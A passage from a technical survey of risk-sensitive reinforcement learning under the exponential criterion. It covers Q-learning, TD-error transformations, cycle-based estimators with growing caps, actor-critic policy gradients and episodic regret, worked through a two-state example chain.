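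The equation describes the learner only if the estimates stay bounded and the reference entry V(x₀) stays away from zero. Additive rules have no counterpart to the second requirement. If V(x₀) becomes very small, the next target can be enormous, and the noise can exceed any fixed multiple of the table's size. Positive starting values and step sizes below 1 keep all entries positive, but they do not alone guarantee a positive lower bound.

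*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026), which presents the newest algorithm in this line, states the requirement explicitly. It assumes that, after some finite time, the mean square of every target stays below a constant and the mean target at the reference entry stays above a positive constant. These conditions depend on the estimates, so a user cannot check them from the model in advance. For a fixed policy, the lower bound holds if the chain can stay at the reference state. On the persistent chain with Calm as the reference, for example, the mean target at Calm is always at least 0.9.

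Lin and colleagues also assume that the agent tries every combination of state and actions in a positive fraction of all steps, and that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every policy. Each entry has its own step size, which shrinks with the number n of updates to that entry. A further condition on the step sizes keeps the learning of rarely visited entries from falling behind that of the others. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy this condition, but step sizes of n^(−0.6) do not, even though they meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

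The problem is to keep a process inside a set of safe states while keeping its average cost low. An emergency controller maximises the long-run rate of survival in the safe set. This is an exponential criterion whose per-step reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next state is safe. The agent does not know this probability but does not need to estimate it, because a target equal to the usual ratio of Q-values if the next state is safe and zero otherwise already has the correct mean. A second controller learns with much smaller steps and minimises average cost under a twisted kernel that favours safe successors. If some emergency policy can keep the process safe with certainty whatever the second controller does, the policy learned in the limit does so too. This guarantee does not cover training, when the agent explores and may leave the safe set.

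### Transforming the errors instead

Biswas and Borkar call the development of reinforcement learning for the long-run exponential criterion "rather limited", and note that much of the literature on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning uses other definitions of risk. In an influential example, *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Neuneier and Mihatsch rejected exponential utility, writing that "it is not possible to formulate a corresponding model-free learning algorithm". They were working with discounted returns, so Borkar's rule for the undiscounted criterion does not directly contradict them.

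Their alternative leaves the costs alone and transforms the TD error. Let δ be the usual error, the target minus the current estimate. With costs, the rule is

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η(1 + κ)δ if δ is positive, and Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η(1 − κ)δ if it is negative.

Neuneier and Mihatsch use rewards, so their weights are reversed. When κ is between 0 and 1, the rule gives more weight to unpleasant surprises than to pleasant ones. At κ = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and as κ tends to 1 the policy approaches the one with the best worst-case outcome.

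The transformation only changes the slope of the update, which stays between 1 − |κ| and 1 + |κ|. The update is therefore still a contraction, with factor 1 − η(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ), provided that η(1 + |κ|) ≤ 1, and the standard convergence proofs apply. A larger |κ| brings the factor closer to 1 and slows learning. Neuneier and Mihatsch state the contraction for all η below 1, but with κ = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.9, one application can double the distance between two tables. This is harmless in learning with step sizes that shrink to zero, because they eventually meet the condition.

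They tested the rule on an artificial share price that tends to rise and is more likely to crash the higher it gets. At each step the agent holds either cash or shares, and buying shares incurs a transaction cost. As κ increases, the agent invests in fewer situations, with only five at κ = 0.9 and none at κ = 1. Starting from a price at which a crash was likely, they simulated 10,000 runs for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values of κ led to fewer losses, while the distribution of gains hardly changed.

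The rule optimises a different measure of risk, the expectile. The estimate stops moving when (1 + κ) times its mean shortfall below the target equals (1 − κ) times its mean excess above it. By definition, the estimate is then the expectile of the target at level τ = (1 + κ)/2, and τ = 0.5 gives the mean. The learned value of a state is therefore its cost plus γ times the expectile of the next state's value, with the expectile taken again at each step.

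For two possible next states, the expectile is the mean after multiplying the odds of the worse one by τ/(1 − τ). The twisted kernel also raises the odds of the worse state, but by a factor that depends on how much worse it is, and the opponent that chooses the kernel is subject to an entropy penalty. The two criteria are therefore hard to match. In an average-cost version of the rule, κ = 0.17 gives 0.585 for the independent chain, the same as the exponential criterion with α = ln 2. For the persistent chain, the same κ gives 0.649, while the exponential criterion gives 0.865. Delétang and colleagues likewise conclude that policies learned by the transformed rule have no formal correspondence to the entropic risk.

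The expectile has one practical advantage. Doubling all costs doubles it, so κ does not depend on the units of cost, whereas α does.

### Finding a root instead of taking a logarithm

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) generalised the idea by applying a utility function of the designer's choice to the TD error, and proved that the resulting Q-learning algorithm converges. With a suitable function, the agent shows different attitudes to gains and losses, as prospect theory predicts for people. In brain scans of human subjects, the transformed error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward processing.

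Such rules find what the finance literature calls a shortfall risk. For a loss function ℓ that increases and has ℓ(0) = 0, the shortfall risk of a cost X is the number m with

E[ℓ(X − m)] = 0.

The expectile has a loss function made of two straight lines. The loss ℓ(z) = exp(αz) − 1 instead gives the condition E[exp(α(X − m))] = 1, so m is the entropic risk. This condition has no logarithm and only requires the expectation of ℓ(X − m) to be zero. Robbins and Monro solved this kind of problem with single samples.

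Wang and Delage bring this to the average criterion with the update

v(x) ← v(x) + η ℓ(c(x) + v(y) − v(x₀) − v(x)),

which they state for Q-values and for general reference functions. They leave its convergence open, because the limiting differential equation is nonlinear and hard to analyse. For the exponential loss, however, this equation is already familiar. Dividing Borkar's update by V(x) shows that it changes V(x) by a fraction η[exp(αδ) − 1], where δ is the error in the bracket above. When η is small, this is the same as adding (η/α) ℓ(δ) to v(x). With exponential loss, the shortfall rule and Borkar's rule therefore follow the same limiting equation in different coordinates, apart from a constant change of speed.

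The two rules behave differently when errors are large. Suppose that α = ln 2, η = 0.1, v(Calm) = 0 and, because of a poor initial guess, v(Bad) = 10. When the chain moves from Calm to Bad, the shortfall rule raises v(Calm) by 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. Since ℓ is never below −1, each later visit can lower v(Calm) by at most 0.1, so undoing the jump takes over 1,000 visits. Borkar's rule raises V(Calm) from 1 to 103.3, which increases log₂ V(Calm) by only 6.7, and each later step that stays in Calm reduces V(Calm) by about a tenth.

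Delétang and colleagues propose a gentler transformation. In terms of costs, they multiply the error δ by 2/(1 + exp(−αδ)), which is near 2 for large positive errors and near 0 for large negative ones. They prove that the estimate settles at the entropic risk if the targets are normally distributed. For other distributions it does not, and their test with uniform samples shows a bias. For the costs A, B and C compared earlier, with α = 1, the rule settles at 1.555, 1.620 and 1.405, whereas the entropic risks are 1.434, 1.674 and 1.297. It ranks the three correctly but puts B only 0.065 above A instead of 0.240.

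### Cancelling the bias with extra samples

Wang and Delage's other method keeps the logarithm and corrects for its bias. It applies to many risk measures and uses multilevel Monte Carlo, which turns a sequence of progressively less biased estimates into an unbiased one.

For the persistent chain in Calm with correct values, estimates that average one, two, four and eight next states inside the logarithm have means of 0.320, 0.456, 0.595 and 0.709. The means tend to 0.865. The correct value is therefore the first mean plus the sum of all the increases that follow, and an agent can estimate this infinite sum by sampling one of its terms at random. For each update, it

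- draws a number N from a geometric distribution, so that N has probability r(1 − r)ᴺ,
- draws 2ᴺ⁺¹ next states from the same state and action,
- computes the estimate from all of them and subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves, and
- divides this difference by the probability of N and adds the one-sample estimate.

Dividing by the probability makes each increase count in full on average, so the result is unbiased.

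The method can need many samples per update. The expected number is 2r/(2r − 1) for r > 1/2 and infinite otherwise, but Wang and Delage's proof that the variance is controlled requires r < 1/2. Their theorem therefore applies only where an update needs infinitely many samples on average. In their experiments, the method also converged for some r between 1/2 and 3/4. The method requires a simulator because an agent in the real world cannot return to the same state at will to draw another sample.

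Wang and Delage compared the multilevel method with the shortfall rule on a random problem with ten states and five actions, for an expectile with τ = 0.75. With r = 0.6, 1,000 rounds of the multilevel method use about 6,000 samples for each state-action pair. Given the same number of samples, the shortfall rule converged faster and with less variance, although only the multilevel method has a convergence proof.

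Neither method improves on Borkar's for the exponential criterion. The multilevel theorem covers shortfall risks whose loss function has a slope between two positive bounds. It excludes the exponential, whose slope ranges from arbitrarily close to zero to arbitrarily large, and Wang and Delage refer readers to Borkar's algorithm for this case.

### Linear features

All these rules store a separate value for every state or state-action pair, which is impossible in large problems. Basu, Bhattacharyya and Borkar (2008), in *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost*, replaced these stored values with a weighted sum of features, V(x) ≈ φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a short list of numbers describing state x and w is the vector of learned weights. As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note, neither Borkar's Q-learning nor his earlier actor-critic algorithm uses such an approximation.

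The algorithm evaluates a fixed policy. It accumulates two matrices along the run,

A = Σ exp(αc(x)) φ(x)φ(y)ᵀ and B = Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ,

with one term for each observed move from x to y, and updates the weights by

w ← w + η [B⁻¹Aw / max(φ(x₀)·w, ε) − w].

B⁻¹A is a least-squares regression that finds the weights whose values come closest to MV, counting each state in proportion to how often the chain visits it. The rule is therefore the power method with a projection Π onto the features after every multiplication. The small constant ε prevents division by a number near zero. The reference value φ(x₀)·w tends to μ, the largest eigenvalue of the projected matrix ΠM, and the estimate of J is (ln μ)/α.

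For this to work, ΠM must have no negative entries, because the Perron-Frobenius theorem does not apply otherwise. Basu and colleagues therefore require nonnegative, orthogonal features. This restriction is severe because two nonnegative features are orthogonal only if no state has a positive value for both, so each state can have at most one active feature. In effect, the designer divides the states into groups and fixes the relative values within each group, and the algorithm learns only one scale factor per group. Guin and colleagues use the same rule in their 2025 actor-critic algorithm. They keep the restriction and also require the chain to be irreducible on the states that the features cover.

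The two-state chain shows how much depends on the choice of features. With a single feature that is 1 in Calm and f in Bad, the persistent chain has

μ = (0.9 + 0.3f + 1.8f²)/(1 + f²).

| f | μ | Estimate of J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.799 |
| 4.61 | 1.8217 | 0.865 |
| 6 | 1.8243 | 0.867 |
| 9.22 | 1.8217 | 0.865 |
| 20 | 1.8127 | 0.858 |

With f = 1 the feature cannot distinguish the states, and the estimate is 0.585, the same as from averaging exp(αc). With f = 9.22 the feature is the true relative value function and the estimate is exact. The estimate is also exact at f = 4.61, although the relative values are wrong by a factor of two. Karmakar and Bhatnagar prove that this happens whenever the feature is the left eigenvector of M divided by the stationary probabilities. A good estimate of J therefore doesn't show that the values are good enough for choosing actions.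 At f = 2 the estimate is off by only 0.07, but an agent that relied on these values would turn down the optimal repair, which costs 0.5.

Basu and colleagues gave a bound on the error, and Karmakar and Bhatnagar explain why it is uninformative for large problems. For s states, the bound is

ln(λ/μ) ≤ ln(1 + (‖M‖ + ‖ΠM‖)^(1−1/s) ‖M − ΠM‖^(1/s) / μ).

The bound comes from a theorem about arbitrary matrices. It depends on the difference between the two matrices only through the s-th root of that difference, where s is the number of states. For large s this root is close to 1, however well the features fit. Karmakar and Bhatnagar illustrate this with one matrix whose entries all equal p and another whose entries all equal a slightly smaller number q. If p is 1% larger than q, the true value of ln(λ/μ) is 0.01, but the bound is 0.78 for ten states and tends to 1.10 as the number of states grows.

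Their own bounds use the fact that M is nonnegative and irreducible. The simplest, which assumes that all transition probabilities are positive, is

ln(λ/μ) ≤ the average of ln(M(x, y)/(ΠM)(x, y)) over the transitions of the twisted chain.

They derive the bound from an inequality by Ravindra Bapat. It also follows from Donsker and Varadhan's formula if the opponent for ΠM uses the twisted kernel of M. The bound is exact for the matrices with equal entries, whatever their size.

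The new bound is less impressive on the persistent chain with f = 1, where the estimate of J is too low by 0.28. The new bound allows an error of 0.84 and the old one 1.43, though J cannot exceed 1. Evaluating the new bound also requires the eigenvectors of M, which an agent that needs an approximation does not have. Karmakar and Bhatnagar give another bound that uses only the matrix entries, but on this chain it allows λ and μ to differ by up to 48, when they actually differ by 0.32. The bounds are therefore more useful for understanding which features work than for certifying a result.

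Karmakar and Bhatnagar also describe a TD version that updates the weights after each transition without accumulating matrices:

w ← w + η [exp(αc(x)) φ(y)·w / (φ(x₀)·w) − φ(x)·w] φ(x).

They prove that its reference value converges to the true λ if the weights stay bounded and ΦΦᵀ = D⁻¹, where Φ is the matrix with rows φ(x) and D is the diagonal matrix of stationary probabilities. Because D⁻¹ has full rank, the second condition requires at least as many features as states, so the theorem guarantees zero error only when using features saves no memory.

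## Trajectory estimates and policy gradients, 2001 to 2025

A running average of the costs along a single long run converges to the average cost, but the same run does not give us J. If we take the exponential of α times its total cost, then take the logarithm and divide by α times the number of steps, the exponential and the logarithm cancel. This leaves the average cost, which is 0.5 for the persistent chain, while J is 0.865. J contains an expectation over runs, and Moharrami and colleagues point out that we cannot exchange this expectation with the average over time.

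Averaging over many separate runs would work in principle, but the runs that contribute most to the average are too rare. On the persistent chain with α = ln 2, their probability falls from about 4 in 10,000 for runs of a hundred steps to less than 1 in 10³³ for runs of a thousand. Short runs avoid this problem, but their entropic risk per step is still far from J.

### Cutting the path into cycles

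One long path does contain many independent samples of something else. Each time the chain returns to a reference state x₀, it starts afresh, so the stretches between visits are independent of each other and have the same distribution. Let Λ = ln λ, which equals αJ. As we saw with the eigenvalue equation, Λ is the only number for which

E[exp(sum of (αc − Λ) over a cycle)] = 1,

where a cycle starts at x₀ and ends just before the next visit. Moharrami and colleagues use this equation to estimate Λ without learning a value function. Call the exponential in the brackets the weight W of the cycle. If Λ̂ is the current estimate, the natural update after each cycle is

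Λ̂ ← Λ̂ + η(W − 1),

with W computed from Λ̂. An average weight above 1 means that the estimate is too low. This looks like an ordinary Robbins–Monro problem.

On the persistent chain with Calm as the reference state, nine cycles out of ten consist of a single step in Calm and cost nothing. The others contain a spell in Bad. A cycle with k bad steps has k + 1 steps in all, so its weight is 2ᵏ/ℓᵏ⁺¹, where ℓ = exp(Λ̂). Summing over all cycles gives the expected weight

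(1/ℓ) × [0.9 + 0.02/(ℓ − 1.8)],

which equals 1 at ℓ = 1.8217, the correct eigenvalue.

### Two ways for the update to fail

The formula holds only for ℓ above 1.8, the same threshold that limited the Jacobi-like method. At or below it, the expected exponential over a bad spell is infinite. In terms of Λ̂, the threshold is 0.588 and the correct value is 0.600, so an estimate only 0.012 too low has no finite average update, and no differential equation describes its motion.

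Moharrami and colleagues show where this boundary comes from by rewriting the expected weight as an average over the twisted kernel, the altered chain that favours costly paths:

expected weight = twisted average of exp(cycle length × (Λ − Λ̂)).

If the estimate is too low, the weight grows exponentially with the length of the cycle, and the average is finite only if long cycles are rare enough to offset that growth. On the persistent chain, bad spells under the twisted kernel last 84 steps on average, so the estimate can be too low by only about 1/84, or 0.012, before the average becomes infinite. This margin shrinks as bad spells get longer.

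For small α, the estimate may never reach the dangerous region. Once Λ̂ is below α times the lowest possible cost, every cycle has a weight of at least 1, so Λ̂ cannot fall further. On the persistent chain, this keeps the mean finite if α plus the largest step size is below about 0.105. A user who does not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate this limit in advance.

The second failure occurs even when the estimate is exactly right. At ℓ = 1.8217, each bad step multiplies the weight by 1.098. The mean weight is 1, but the mean squared weight is a sum whose terms grow by a factor of

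0.9 × 4/1.8217² = 1.085

per step, so the variance is infinite. For the independent chain, with λ = 1.5, the corresponding factor is 0.5 × 4/1.5² = 0.889, and the variance is exactly 1. The difference is one of degree, because the independent chain also has infinite variance once α exceeds about 0.88. For the persistent chain, the limit is about 0.153.

In a simulation, the infinite variance appears as long quiet periods with occasional large jumps. With the correct estimate, a one-step cycle has a weight of 0.549 and lowers Λ̂ slightly. Only cycles with at least seven bad steps raise it, and these make up about one cycle in 19. A quarter of the mean weight comes from spells of more than 58 bad steps, which occur in one cycle out of 4,500. An agent that has not yet seen such a spell will underestimate the cost.

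When a long spell comes, the correction can be far too large. Suppose the step size in cycle m is 1/m, the estimate is correct, and the tenth cycle contains 50 bad steps. Its weight is 58.5, so Λ̂ jumps from 0.60 to 6.35. Later cycles can lower it by at most 1/m each, so undoing the jump takes more than 3,000 cycles. The shortfall rule also had unlimited steps up and bounded steps down.

### A cap that grows

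As a remedy, Moharrami and colleagues propose replacing W with the smaller of W and a cap B. This makes the mean and variance finite for every estimate, so the update converges. However, it converges to the solution of the capped equation, which is too low because the cap removes part of the weight of long bad spells.

| Cap B | Estimate of J |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.826 |
| 1,000 | 0.848 |
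| 10,000 | 0.856 |
| none | 0.865 |

The cap B must grow during learning to remove the error, but slowly enough for the shrinking steps to control the noise. Moharrami and colleagues set B in cycle m to η_m^(−β), where η_m is the step size and β lies between 0 and 0.5. They prove that Λ̂ then converges to Λ with probability 1 if the steps sum to infinity and the sum of η_m^(2(1−β)) is finite. The second condition is the usual one on squared step sizes, adjusted for the cap because the noise in one update is at most of order B, and η_m²B² = η_m^(2(1−β)). The theorem covers every α > 0 on any finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic.

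With η_m = 1/m and β = 0.4, the cap in the tenth cycle is 2.5, and the 50-step spell raises Λ̂ by only 0.15. But the cap reaches 100 only after 100,000 cycles and 1,000 after about 32 million. Even without noise, the learner's target would still be 0.826 after 100,000 cycles. A larger β helps only up to a point, because with these step sizes the cap must grow more slowly than the square root of m. The theorem guarantees convergence to the right limit but not its speed, and convergence can be very slow on a persistent chain.

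Borkar's Q-learning rule does not have this difficulty on the same chain. It also multiplies exponentials, but it uses the stored value of the next state instead of the spell's observed outcome, so the noise in a target is finite when the stored values are correct. The cycle method's noise comes from storing a single number instead of a table.

### The gradient of an eigenvalue

Besides estimating J for a fixed policy, an algorithm must improve the policy. In large problems, the designer usually describes the policy by a parameter vector θ, which determines the probability μ(a | x) of each action in each state, and improves it by small steps against the gradient of the cost. Borkar (2001) derived this gradient for the exponential criterion in *A sensitivity formula for risk-sensitive cost and the actor-critic algorithm* and used it in an actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor adjusts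 the policy and the critic estimates the values that the actor needs.

Prashanth and Fu give a derivation based on Borkar's. When the policy is random, each entry of the tilted matrix is an average over actions, and the eigenvalue equation becomes

λh(x) = Σₐ μ(a | x) exp(αc(x, a)) Σ P(y | x, a) h(y).

Define the score of an action by

q(x, a) = exp(αc(x, a)) Σ P(y | x, a) h(y) / (λh(x)).

The equation then states that the scores in each state average to 1 under the policy. Actions with a score below 1 are better than the policy's average. Now differentiate with respect to θ and divide by λh(x). Writing z(x) for the gradient of ln h(x), and P̃ for the twisted kernel, we get

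∇Λ + z(x) = Σₐ ∇μ(a | x) q(x, a) + Σ P̃(x, y) z(y).

The unknown z appears on both sides. If we average both sides over the long-run distribution π̃ of the twisted kernel, the two terms with z become equal, because one more step of the chain does not change that distribution. They cancel, which leaves

∇Λ = Σₓ π̃(x) Σₐ ∇μ(a | x) q(x, a).

The gradient of the average cost has the same form, but with additive values and the ordinary long-run distribution π. The exponential criterion depends mainly on the states that costly runs visit, but the agent's data come from ordinary runs. The persistent chain spends half its time in Bad, while its twisted version spends 97.7% there.

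This difference can reverse the gradient. Suppose the agent cannot tell Calm from Bad and orders a repair in either state with the same probability u. As before, a repair in Bad costs 0.5 extra and raises the chance of leaving from 0.1 to 0.5. In Calm it also costs 0.5 but has no effect. At u = 0 and α = ln 2, repairing has a score of 0.861 in Bad and 1.414 in Calm, while doing nothing has a score of 1 in both. The derivative of Λ with respect to u is therefore

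0.977 × (0.861 − 1) + 0.023 × (1.414 − 1) = −0.127,

so the agent should repair more often. Indeed, raising u from 0 to 0.5 reduces J from 0.865 to 0.810. If we weight the two states by the time that the real chain spends in them, we get 0.5 × (−0.139) + 0.5 × 0.414 = 0.137 instead. A learner that used these weights would stay at u = 0, even with perfect estimates of the scores.

Prashanth and Fu write that sampling from the twisted distribution is not practically feasible, since it depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. The algorithm they present avoids the need for it by storing a separate probability for every state and action. The derivative for one state's probabilities then contains π̃(x) only as a positive factor, and leaving the factor out changes the speed at which the policy improves in that state but not the direction. The update after taking action a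 in state x is, in essence,

μ(a | x) ← μ(a | x) − η′[Q(x, a) − Q(x, a₀)],

where a₀ is a fixed action whose probability makes up the remainder. A projection keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. (Prashanth and Fu print this update with a plus sign, which would favour the more expensive actions. The differential equation that they first derive from it has the correct minus sign.) The critic is the tabular rule from the previous section, with the next action that the agent actually takes in place of the best one.

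The actor and critic run on two timescales. The actor's step size η′ becomes negligible compared with the critic's, so the policy is effectively fixed during the critic's updates and the Q-values are effectively correct during the actor's. Borkar proves convergence with probability 1 by adapting the differential-equation method to this setting. In Prashanth and Fu's version, the agent also tries a random action with a small probability ε, so it only gets close to an optimal policy.

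Dropping π̃(x) fails once states share parameters, as in the repair example, because the dropped factors then determine how much weight each state gets. Prashanth and Fu add that the set of policies a parameterisation can express need not be convex, so the projection step may also fail.

### Reweighting whole cycles

Importance weights offer a way to estimate the correct gradient from ordinary data. An event that is three times as likely under the twisted kernel as under the real chain counts three times. For a complete cycle, this ratio is simply W, because the values h at the two ends belong to the same state and cancel. If each cost depends only on the state and the action, the gradient is

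∇Λ = E[W × sum of ∇ ln μ(a | x) over the cycle] / E[W × cycle length],

where both expectations are now over the real chain and W uses the correct Λ. Moharrami and colleagues obtain this by applying the implicit function theorem to the cycle equation: when θ changes, Λ has to change just enough to keep the expected weight at 1. They note that the result agrees with Borkar's formula. Since the denominator is positive, their algorithm leaves it out.

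The weights again have infinite variance unless α is small, and a simple cap no longer solves the problem. If the learner caps each gradient sample, the average of the samples may not be the gradient of any function. If it caps W in the cycle equation and then differentiates, the result can change abruptly when a cycle's weight crosses the cap, so the gradient may not be smooth enough for the proof or may not exist.

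Moharrami and colleagues therefore use a smooth cap. Weights up to B stay as they are. A larger weight becomes

B × (1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + s⁴/24), where s = ln(W/B),

which consists of the first five terms of the series for W itself. The capped weight still grows without limit, but only like the fourth power of the cycle's excess cost. With B = 10, a cycle on the persistent chain with 100 bad steps goes from 6,200 to about 1,400, and one with 200 bad steps goes from 71 million to 34,000. Since the probability of a long cycle falls geometrically, the variance is now finite. The capped cost is no longer the logarithm of an eigenvalue and has no Poisson equation, so Borkar's derivation does not apply to it. The implicit function theorem still does.

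After each return to x₀, the algorithm updates θ and Λ̂ together with step sizes of the same order, so there is only one timescale. A simplified, noise-free version of the proof shows why this can work. While Λ̂ is above the true cost of the current policy, the expected weight is below 1 and Λ̂ falls. If Λ̂ ever equals the true cost, it momentarily stops changing, but the policy is still improving, so the true cost drops below Λ̂ and never exceeds it again. Λ̂ therefore eventually moves in only one direction. Since it is bounded, it converges, and its limit must equal the true cost.

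With a fixed cap B, the capped cost converges and its gradient tends to zero with probability 1. A large enough B makes the gradient of the true cost as small as desired. With a growing B, the gradient of the true cost also tends to zero, but the theorem requires that the largest change in the capped cost over all policies, summed over every increase in B, be finite. Moharrami and colleagues prove that suitable sequences of caps exist but do not say how to compute one. They report that caps of the form η_m^(−β) always worked in preliminary simulations, and leave the proof open. As with most policy gradient methods, a zero gradient does not guarantee that the policy is optimal.

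The theorem also assumes that the chain keeps returning to x₀ under every policy, including any limit of policies. The gradient of each transition probability must be at most a constant times that probability, which bounds each step's contribution to the sum.

High variance has remained a common complaint. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco), which focuses on neural networks, states that existing policy gradient methods for entropic risk need high-variance and numerically unstable updates, and that this has limited them to simple tasks and tabular settings.

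A related difficulty occurs at the opposite end of the risk scale. In *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a system whose state is multiplied at each step by 1 + BK, where K is the controller's gain and B is now a random disturbance. They minimise the expected logarithm of |1 + BK|, the limit of a family of exponential criteria as the risk parameter tends to 0. The gradient sample, B/(1 + BK), grows without bound as B approaches −1/K. At the best gain, −1/K always lies inside the range of B, so the variance is infinite. A single step can cause this problem, without a long costly spell. Near −1/K, the samples are large and positive on one side and large and negative on the other, so Pan and colleagues pair each disturbance with its mirror image across that point to cancel the large values. This leaves the estimate unbiased when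 the distribution of B is known. Cycle weights are never negative, so they cannot cancel in this way, and capping them inevitably loses some accuracy.

### Reweighting single steps

The actor-critic algorithm of Guin and colleagues (2025) applies importance weights to one transition at a time. It starts from the equation for z above, before the averaging. This has exactly the form of the additive Poisson equation: ∇Λ takes the place of the average cost, z that of the relative values, and the twisted kernel that of the transition matrix. The agent can therefore learn ∇Λ with an average-cost TD rule, as long as it corrects for the fact that its data come from the real chain. For a move from x to y, the correction is

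ρ = exp(αc(x, a)) h(y) / (λh(x)).

For a table of values, the update is

z(x) ← z(x) + η[(ρ − 1)∇ ln μ(a | x) + ρz(y) − z(x₀) − z(x)],

and z(x₀) tends to ∇Λ. Subtracting 1 from ρ in the first term does not change its mean, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1.

On the persistent chain, ρ is 0.549 for staying in Calm, 5.06 for moving to Bad, 1.098 for staying there and 0.119 for returning. W is the product of these factors over a cycle, and it has no upper limit. The TD rule instead multiplies only one factor by a stored estimate, so when the values of h are accurate, the noise stays in proportion to the size of the estimates. Average-cost learning satisfies the same condition. Exponential costs therefore require a multiplicative equation to find h, but an additive equation is enough for the gradient.

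The full algorithm works on three timescales:

- The fastest updates learn h and λ with the linear-feature rule of Basu and colleagues.
- The intermediate updates learn z, using a second set of features that need not be nonnegative or orthogonal.
- The slowest updates change the policy by moving θ against z(x₀), with a projection that keeps θ bounded.

The intermediate updates need care because TD learning with features can diverge when the data come from one chain and the targets belong to another. Suppose z is a single number times a feature that is 1 in Calm and 2 in Bad, and the learner subtracts a known average. Errors would shrink if the data came from the twisted chain, but with data from the real persistent chain they grow at a rate of 0.24 per unit of step size. Subtracting z(x₀) instead of the average stabilises this example, but does not work for every feature.

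Guin and colleagues therefore use a gradient-TD correction. The algorithm uses a second set of weights to regress the TD errors on the features, and it changes z to reduce the errors that the features can predict. For a fixed policy, the estimates then converge if two matrices are invertible, regardless of which chain supplied the data. The policy parameters converge to the set where the estimated gradient, after projection, is zero. If the features represent h and z poorly, the estimated gradient can be zero where the true one is not, so in this respect the guarantee is weaker than that of Moharrami and colleagues. But the agent learns from every step instead of waiting for a return to x₀.

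### What the grid experiments measured

The experiments compare the two algorithms on square grids with 9, 100 and 10,000 cells. The agent can stay where it is or try to move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The move goes as intended with probability 0.5 and otherwise goes in one of the other directions. Some cells always cost 10. In the rest, even-numbered actions cost 6 if the move succeeds and 8 if it fails, and odd-numbered actions cost 1 or 9. The odd actions have a lower average cost, 5 against 7, but a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1. Considering only the immediate cost, an agent with exponential utility should prefer the odd actions when α is below about 0.345 and the even ones when it is above.

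Guin and colleagues ran the new risk-sensitive algorithm and the older one by Moharrami and colleagues with α = 0.001 and α = 1, along with actor-critic methods for average and discounted cost. On 9 cells, the two risk-sensitive algorithms found policies with similar means and standard deviations of cost. On 100 cells with α = 1, the new algorithm's policy had a lower standard deviation than the older one's. With α = 0.001, where the right policy is close to the risk-neutral one, the new algorithm's results were close to those of the average-cost and discounted methods, and the older algorithm's were further away. On 10,000 cells with α = 1, the new algorithm's costs varied less than those of the other three. With α = 0.001, the older algorithm reduced neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

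It also took longer to run. The table gives the average computing time in seconds for 100 million steps.

| Cells | Guin and colleagues | Moharrami and colleagues | Average cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11,045 | 20,715 | 7,539 | 7,404 |
| 100 | 11,613 | 20,619 | 7,464 | 7,412 |
| 10,000 | 33,153 | 49,597 | 17,895 | 17,828 |

Guin and colleagues attribute the slower learning to higher variance. Long cycles would explain much of it. If the agent visits all cells about equally often, it returns to a given cell of the largest grid about once every 10,000 steps. In 100 million steps, the cycle method makes about 10,000 updates, each with a weight whose exponent sums about 10,000 terms.

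None of these comparisons shows which algorithm's J was lower. Guin and colleagues plot a "running risk-sensitive cost", by which their algorithm does well on every grid, but they compute it as the logarithm of the average of exp(α × cost) over recent single steps. This is the measure that gave 0.585 for both the independent and the persistent chain. It equals αJ when costs are independent from step to step, but on a grid they are not, because an agent near a group of high-cost cells is likely to incur a cost of 10 several times in a row.

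The repair example shows that the single-step measure can be misleading. When a repair in Bad costs 1 extra, the measure, after division by α, is 0.585 for both never repairing and always repairing, although always repairing has a much higher J. If the repair costs 0.9 instead, the measure favours always repairing, although its J is 1.022, still well above the 0.865 for never repairing. The lower standard deviations are reasonable evidence that the new algorithm learned to choose the steadier actions. The experimenters could easily have tested the learned policies directly on the smaller grids, where they knew every transition probability, by computing each policy's J from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with 9 or 100 rows.

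## Episodic tasks and neural networks, 2019 to 2026

The exponential criterion is much easier to work with when every run stops after a fixed number of steps H. The total cost has an upper limit, so its expected exponential is finite for every α. There is also no long-run growth rate to find, so the agent doesn't need an eigenvalue or a reference state.

Research on such runs, called episodes, usually maximises a total reward R instead of minimising a cost. The objective is

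V = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where β = −α if rewards are negative costs. An agent with β below 0 is therefore risk-averse, and one with β above 0 is risk-seeking.

### Working backwards from the last step

Let Uₕ(x, a) be the expected exponential of β times the reward from step h to the end, if the agent takes action a in state x and then acts optimally. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so U is 1. Earlier values follow from

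Uₕ(x, a) = exp(βr(x, a)) Σ P(y | x, a) Uₕ₊₁(y),

where Uₕ₊₁(y) belongs to the best action in y. That is the action with the largest U if β is positive and the smallest if β is negative. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this the exponential Bellman equation. As in Borkar's Q-learning, a single observed transition gives an unbiased target for U, though not for V.

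For a fixed policy, this is again the recursion hₙ₊₁ = Mhₙ, but the agent now needs the values after H steps instead of their growth rate. Suppose each step of the persistent chain earns 1 in Calm and 0 in Bad. Over ten steps with β = −ln 2, V is 10 − 8.05 = 1.95, while the mean total reward is 5. The recursion also works for the chain with an absorbing Calm state, which had no positive eigenvector. However, the agent needs a separate table for every step because the values depend on how many steps remain.

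### The cost of learning

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the first bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*. This loss, called regret, is the optimal V minus the V of the policy used, summed over K episodes. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

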